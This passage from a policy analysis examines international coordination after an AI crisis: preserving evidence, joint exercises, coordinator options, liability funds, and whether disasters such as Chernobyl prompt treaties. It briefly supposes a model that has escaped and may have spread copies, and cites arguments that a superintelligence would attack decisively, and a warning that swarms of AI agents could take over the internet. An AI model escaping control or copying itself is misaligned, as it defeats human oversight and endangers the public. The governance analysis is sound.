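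### Monday: who keeps the evidence?

Investigators now want the saved contents of the disconnected machines, which may show how the model escaped and whether other copies exist. They also want the developer's records. After the July incident, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside investigators' account, and the richest data remain sealed, according to Simon. Simon recommends that AI companies, cloud providers and regulators agree in advance on what counts as a reportable incident, how to preserve the evidence and who may examine it.

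The five governments also have to decide what to tell the public. Chatham House favours joint statements about the cause of a crisis, such as one in December 2024 in which Britain and the EU blamed Russia for a cyber threat. Here an American company caused the crisis by accident, so the US government might prefer vague wording, but Ghana would want its citizens to know the cause.

### Joint exercises

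People who have never practised this sequence will not manage it in six hours. The Future Society, Chatham House and the World Internet Conference all recommend exercises. The World Internet Conference points to Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization and several countries practised exchanging information and mobilising staff for a disease outbreak.

A little evidence suggests that even wary neighbours can practise emergency response together. Simon ran an exercise in which Israeli and Jordanian responders dealt with a simulated earthquake, and later helped write a joint procedure for them. The team that used social media found 95.45 per cent of the simulated casualties, and the team that used only conventional methods found 86.36 per cent. These figures would match 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may be only two people.

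In a simple first AI exercise, an organiser could send a test warning to every contact point at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and record how many minutes passed before someone competent replied. This would cost almost nothing and would reveal which contact points are listed but do not work in practice.

### Who should coordinate?

The coordinator could be a UN office, a small group of AI powers or a network of technical agencies.

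Truby favours the UN because an AI emergency would affect countries regardless of their alliances, and because countries without advanced AI would get technical help. All five governments in the example belong to the UN. Truby wants a plan that connects existing arrangements rather than a large new agency. Chatham House suggests that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write procedures for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty, but it also expects forums that work by consensus to be too slow in an emergency. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* gives four reasons why the UN's AI efforts need to be more ambitious, and the first is speed. A UN duty officer could still forward Ghana's warning in minutes, but would have no access to the developer.

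A small group built around the United States and China would have the best access, because its members could give orders to most leading developers and data centres. It could also be the fastest, if its members believed each other. But countries such as Ghana would have no seat, and the members might agree on an account of events that suited them. Chatham House observes that crisis decisions come quickly when people regard an authority as legitimate, and that responses stall when they do not. A lack of legitimacy would therefore slow the group down. Irish and Singaporean officials, for example, might hesitate to act on a request from two powers that had not consulted them.

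The technical agencies could tell Ghana within hours what it was facing, but their network has few members and cannot give orders.

| Coordinator | Speed | Legitimacy | Access to models and computers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN office | Fast for passing on warnings, slow for decisions that need agreement | High, since almost every country is a member | Almost none |
| Small group of AI powers | Fastest if its members trust each other | Low among the countries left out | Best, because members can give orders to companies |
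| Network of technical agencies | Fast among people who already work together | Moderate, and weaker while China is absent | Good for some models, but no power over computers |

The network looks like the best choice for the first day, when most decisions depend on technical knowledge. It would need a duty officer, a mandate from its members and a standing invitation to Chinese specialists. One possible partner is the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which worked with a Cambridge researcher on the World Internet Conference's assessment. The UN office could send warnings to countries outside the network and take over once the main task was helping people whose money or medicine had run out. The US–China channel would still be needed for requests that only those two governments could grant.

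This judgement is based on reasoning about the three bodies, because nobody has tested them. An exercise that gave each body the same scenario and timed its decisions would provide better evidence.

### What could be ready within months?

| Requirement | Who proposes something similar | What governments could do within months | What would need new laws or a treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared triggers | Truby, Chatham House, Gomez and colleagues | Agree on a voluntary list | A binding duty to warn |
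| Contact points at all hours | Truby, World Internet Conference | Name an office and staff it | Nothing |
| Authenticated communication | Truby | Exchange keys and code words | Nothing |
| Named coordinator | Truby, IDAIS | Appoint a duty officer who can convene calls | A body that can give orders |
| Technical teams with access to developers | Chatham House | Form an allied team and sign confidentiality terms | Compulsory access |
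| Authority for urgent requests | The Future Society, Chatham House | Find out which powers already exist | National powers, and a duty to answer foreign requests |
| Knowledge of one another's plans | Mengesha | Start a voluntary registry | Penalties for breaking a commitment |
| Help for states with little capacity | The Future Society, World Internet Conference | List volunteers and draft terms of assistance | Guaranteed funding and immunity for helpers |
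| Joint exercises | The Future Society, Chatham House | Hold a weekend test and a small drill | Compulsory exercises |

Most of the response in the first six hours depends on the third column. The main exception is the power to disconnect a machine at a foreign government's request, which many countries would have to pass a law to create. Cloud companies could fill part of the gap by adding a contract term that lets them suspend a customer after a warning from a recognised contact point.

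Voluntary arrangements have an obvious weakness, since the government with most to hide can ignore them. IDAIS proposes an international body that would make sure states adopt minimum preparations, and suggests that countries could restrict market access for those that fall short. The most detailed treaty plan comes from Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper for CIGI, a Canadian think tank. States would first agree on a general convention and then add protocols on particular problems. One protocol, on global safety and security, could create five bodies:

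- a council for political decisions
- a commission for scientific advice
- an agency to set standards and monitor compliance
- a joint laboratory
- a system for settling disputes

This protocol is mainly about prevention. It would license risky AI systems, confine very risky ones to the joint laboratory and ban the most dangerous until they could be made safe. In the Ghanaian emergency, the agency might know whom to call, and the council could put pressure on a government that refused to help, but only if the council could meet at short notice on a Saturday morning. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would let a core group of states start before others join. That would speed up agreement on the treaty but leave gaps wherever a model could run on a server outside the group.

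Chatham House (2026) considers binding, enforceable coordination close to impossible on many aspects of AI under present conditions, so it recommends drafting agreements now and keeping them ready. For example, a US-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, existed years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For AI, Chatham House wants the scope and main obligations settled in advance, with separate modules that governments can match to the crisis. The terms of assistance for Ghana would make a good first module because they are useful even to countries that disagree about how to regulate AI.

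### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose the disruption costs Ghana $200 million. Its government could sue the developer in California, but in most legal systems it would have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer might blame the cloud providers or the maker of the payment software.

Tran identifies three principles from other fields that might carry over to AI. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove carelessness. "Channelling" makes one party responsible, so that the victim knows whom to claim from. Nuclear liability treaties do this with the operator of a power plant. A pooled fund spreads the cost among many contributors and can pay when no single company could afford to. Private insurers might cover ordinary losses, with governments paying above a ceiling.

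Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should insure a private industry. Tran doubts that governments competing over AI would agree on a binding system, and does not propose a specific institution. Compensation claims between states can succeed, but payment tends to be slow and partial. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and received C$3 million in 1981.

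A modest fund would be easier to agree on than a full liability treaty. A levy of 0.1 per cent on this year's data centre spending would raise nearly $1 billion, enough for a quick first payment to Ghana while lawyers argued about the rest.

The rules on compensation would also affect how quickly a company warns others during an emergency. At 2 a.m., the Californian engineer may worry that admitting the model belongs to the company will cost it $200 million. If a prompt warning counted towards reducing the company's liability, or could not be used in court as an admission, the engineer would have less reason to wait for a lawyer before sending it.

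## Would a disaster make states cooperate?

Governments could set up much of a collective response voluntarily, but a binding duty to warn one another or to answer urgent foreign requests would need agreements that the leading AI powers do not currently want. A disaster might change their minds. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argued in a March 2026 Chatham House study, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, that rapid progress may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious for governments and companies to ignore.

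### How a crisis could break the deadlock

In normal times, ministers who want economic growth, companies that want secrecy and generals who want an advantage can each delay an agreement on AI. In a crisis, leaders have less time to listen to objections, and measures that seemed excessive may seem necessary. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses and compulsory oversight may become open to discussion once officials are responding to an actual failure rather than a predicted one. A "warning shot" is an event that alerts people to a greater danger while they can still do something about it.

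Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they do not expect one to produce good rules automatically. They think the result depends on four things, which the invented payments failure in Ghana can illustrate:

- How leaders frame the event. They might describe it as a fault in one country's payment software or as a danger to every country.
- Who has legitimate authority. Other governments have to accept whoever takes charge, or the response will stall.
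- Which pathways already exist. Crises speed up the use of existing laws and forums but rarely create new ones.
- Whether incentives align. Governments and companies need reasons to keep their promises after public attention moves on.

The financial crisis of 2008 met these conditions fairly well. Banks were failing in all the major economies at once, experts broadly understood why, and central banks already had the powers they needed. COVID-19 met them much less well, because governments argued about its origin and blamed one another. After the WannaCry cyberattack, Britain reorganised its own response to cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had authority over the problem.

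Of these three main cases, only the financial crisis strongly supports the hope that a shock will lead to strong international governance. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the cases for their variety and also interviewed crisis experts. This approach helps explain why outcomes differ, but it cannot show how often a crisis leads to an agreement.

### What earlier shocks produced

Other well-documented shocks that people often compare with AI had equally mixed results.

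| Shock | Did serious harm cross borders? | Was the cause clear? | What was already in place? | International result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | The IAEA and its voluntary safety standards | No treaty, but voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | It threatened to | Largely | A UN forum and substitutes for the chemicals | The Montreal Protocol in 1987 |
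| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | The IAEA, with engineers and treaty drafters | Two treaties within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Much less than Chernobyl | Yes | The IAEA and the 1986 treaties | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | WHO and the health regulations | Amended regulations in 2024 and a Pandemic Agreement in 2025, without the United States |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left their homes. The United States could fix most of the failings itself, so other governments learned what they could from the accident but signed no agreements. The American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its plants, and after Chernobyl, operators around the world copied it. A shock can therefore lead to cooperation years later, if the response to it creates something that others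 can use.

Chernobyl produced treaties quickly partly because the Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, so neither side in the Cold War had to attend a conference organised by the other. The need for a duty to warn was also obvious, because the Soviet government had said nothing about the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later.

The ozone hole led to a treaty before it caused a visible disaster. Scientists identified the danger in 1974, but chemical companies resisted regulation for about a decade. By the time scientists discovered the hole over Antarctica in 1985, the UN's environment programme had prepared a legal framework. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, which turned this powerful opponent of regulation into a supporter. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of the harmful substances, compared with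 1990 levels.

Agreement seems most likely when the harm crosses borders, the cause is clear, a trusted institution exists, a remedy is ready and governments have reasons to adopt it. These conditions are close to Wilkinson and colleagues' list, but the evidence for them is weak. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only five cases, whose outcomes were known before anyone looked for an explanation. Countries signed the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty without waiting for a disaster. A treaty also does not guarantee cooperation when it is needed, since no country admitted to the radioactive release of 2017 despite the 1986 convention.

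### How an AI disaster could drive states apart

An AI disaster would probably meet fewer of these conditions than Chernobyl did. AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and the United States and China both expect to gain from leading in AI. The cause might also be hard to establish. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers whether AI-related pandemics, military developments and cyberattacks would persuade people to restrain AI, but a pathogen designed with AI might look just like a natural one. The developer's records could help identify the cause, but the company might have deleted them or might prefer to hide the misuse, and the attacker might have spread the work across several accounts and models.

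A disaster with a clear cause would not do much to make governments cooperate if it gave them someone to blame. If Chinese hackers used AI to cut off electricity in Texas, Americans would probably be angrier with China than with AI. A failure that stopped payments in China and the United States on the same day, with no attacker, would give their governments a much better reason to cooperate.

Secrecy could prevent a shared response altogether. Governments may classify an accident involving military AI, and then neither the public nor other countries would know there was anything to respond to.

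Governments may also respond by protecting themselves. During the pandemic, rich countries bought up vaccines before poorer ones could get them. After an AI disaster, they might hoard chips, block foreign models and rush to build their own defensive AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* counts a turn towards defensive AI as a failure, because it would not slow the development of more dangerous systems. But it would seem sensible to someone who thinks AI can protect hospitals and power grids better than a pause can. So people who agree about what happened may still disagree about whether governments responded well.

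Smaller incidents may not get much attention. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field took much notice. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The attack did no physical damage, but the company suspended deliveries, drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved. People seem to respond more to disruption in their own lives than to how serious an attack is technically. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that near misses can make people complacent, because when nothing terrible follows, they conclude that the danger was exaggerated. The AI incidents of 2026 could easily have this effect.

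Finally, the harm could be too great to recover from. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would not make a clumsy first attack that people could survive and learn from. Any disaster people did survive would probably come from a weaker system, and they might draw the wrong conclusion from it. After an AI-assisted terrorist attack, for example, developers could argue that the world needed more capable models for defence. A survivable pandemic might also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it.

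The book's website and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* both favour halting the development of more capable AI now, so they have a reason to discourage waiting for a disaster. But even someone who opposes a halt should worry about relying on one, because it would have to be bad enough to change minds and mild enough to leave governments working.

### Could governments act without one?

*Warning shots*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that states do not need a catastrophe before they cooperate. Politicians could often wait for other kinds of disaster to happen because their own lives were not at risk, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The essay compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had exploded one. It also counts the Hugging Face breach as a warning, though one less harmful than a catastrophe.

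The history of nuclear weapons gives only partial support to the idea that a disaster would make states cooperate. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete disarmament, but they could not agree on the details and went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons. Governments that understand how dangerous a technology is may respond by racing to build it before any of them is willing to share control.

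The US–China incident channel is better evidence that states can cooperate modestly without a disaster. The two presidents agreed in May that their governments should discuss AI, two months before the Hugging Face breach. The breach therefore cannot have started the talks, though it may have given them a more specific purpose.

### Companies plan for the day after

Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* on 9 October 2026 that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months of the report.

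Curi describes executives who believed that regulation had no chance of passing at the time. Their planning was mostly about shaping the laws that politicians would turn to afterwards, mainly by educating members of Congress. They expected Democrats to try to shut down AI quickly but run into difficulties such as the economy's dependence on AI investment and the open-weight models that people had already downloaded.

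OpenAI told Curi that its exercises cover many scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The insiders' forecast is also open to dispute, since Curi does not name the insiders or explain how they reached it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched".

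### Whose proposals would be ready?

Politicians who want to act within weeks are likely to choose from proposals that already exist, and may adopt one because it is ready even if it does not fit the problem. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the United States overthrowing the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That government was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow it and the attacks gave them an excuse.

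Several AI bills are already before Congress, including the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). Curi reports that a mandatory kill switch has support from both parties and some of the industry, while some Democrats would pause advanced AI or ban superintelligence. The kill switch looks like the easiest of these to pass after a disaster, but it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

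International proposals are fewer and further from what governments now accept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using current, safe AI. It would suit governments that had come to fear superintelligence, but they could arrange emergency contacts or share evidence under a much more limited agreement. A short treaty on warning and assistance would be more likely to pass quickly, as the nuclear treaties did.

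Companies have a large advantage in this contest because they understand the technology and can afford to lobby. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's annual spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Company proposals may still be good, and politicians would need the companies' technical help. But a developer benefits from rules that limit its liability or that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. One critic quoted by Common Dreams argues that if companies think the danger justifies urgent government action, they should accept binding rules and independent oversight themselves.

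Countries without large AI companies risk having others' rules imposed on them, as happened to many poorer countries after 2008. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that middle powers such as Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates could offer neutral places to negotiate. They would have more influence if they arrived with a text they had already agreed among themselves.

### Does preparing for a crisis weaken prevention?

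Money, specialists and ministers' attention are limited. An engineer who spends a month writing shutdown procedures cannot spend that month testing models for dangerous abilities. Developers might cite a government's emergency plans as a reason to take greater risks, and politicians who expect to regulate after a disaster have an excuse to wait. Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing on rules beforehand.

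Much of the same work serves both prevention and response. A report of stolen model weights could help police recover them before anyone is hurt, and help hospitals prepare in case the police fail. Specialists who test a model before release would also be best able to explain it in an emergency. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that China's general emergency law already covers prevention and response together. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes a weekly US government council that would combine weak warning signs and force decisions before the evidence was complete. Such a council could both delay a model's release and put emergency teams on alert.

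But the overlap is only partial, since stockpiling food does not make a model safer and research into controlling AI systems does not restore a payment network. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance over the next decade of an AI disaster that would cost $100 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion. A prevention programme that cut the chance to 6 per cent would save $4 billion on average. A response programme that cut the damage by a fifth would save an average of $2 billion on its own, or $1.2 billion if prevention was already in place. With these numbers, a government that could afford only one programme should choose prevention if the two cost the same. Adding the response programme would still be worthwhile if it cost less than $1.2 billion.

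If people could not recover from the disaster, the response programme might save nothing unless it stopped the harm early. The larger the share of total risk that comes from such disasters, the more a government should favour prevention. Keeping a list of emergency contacts and testing it on a weekend would take very little from either budget, but moving half of an AI institute's testers into a new emergency agency could leave both testing and emergency response badly done.
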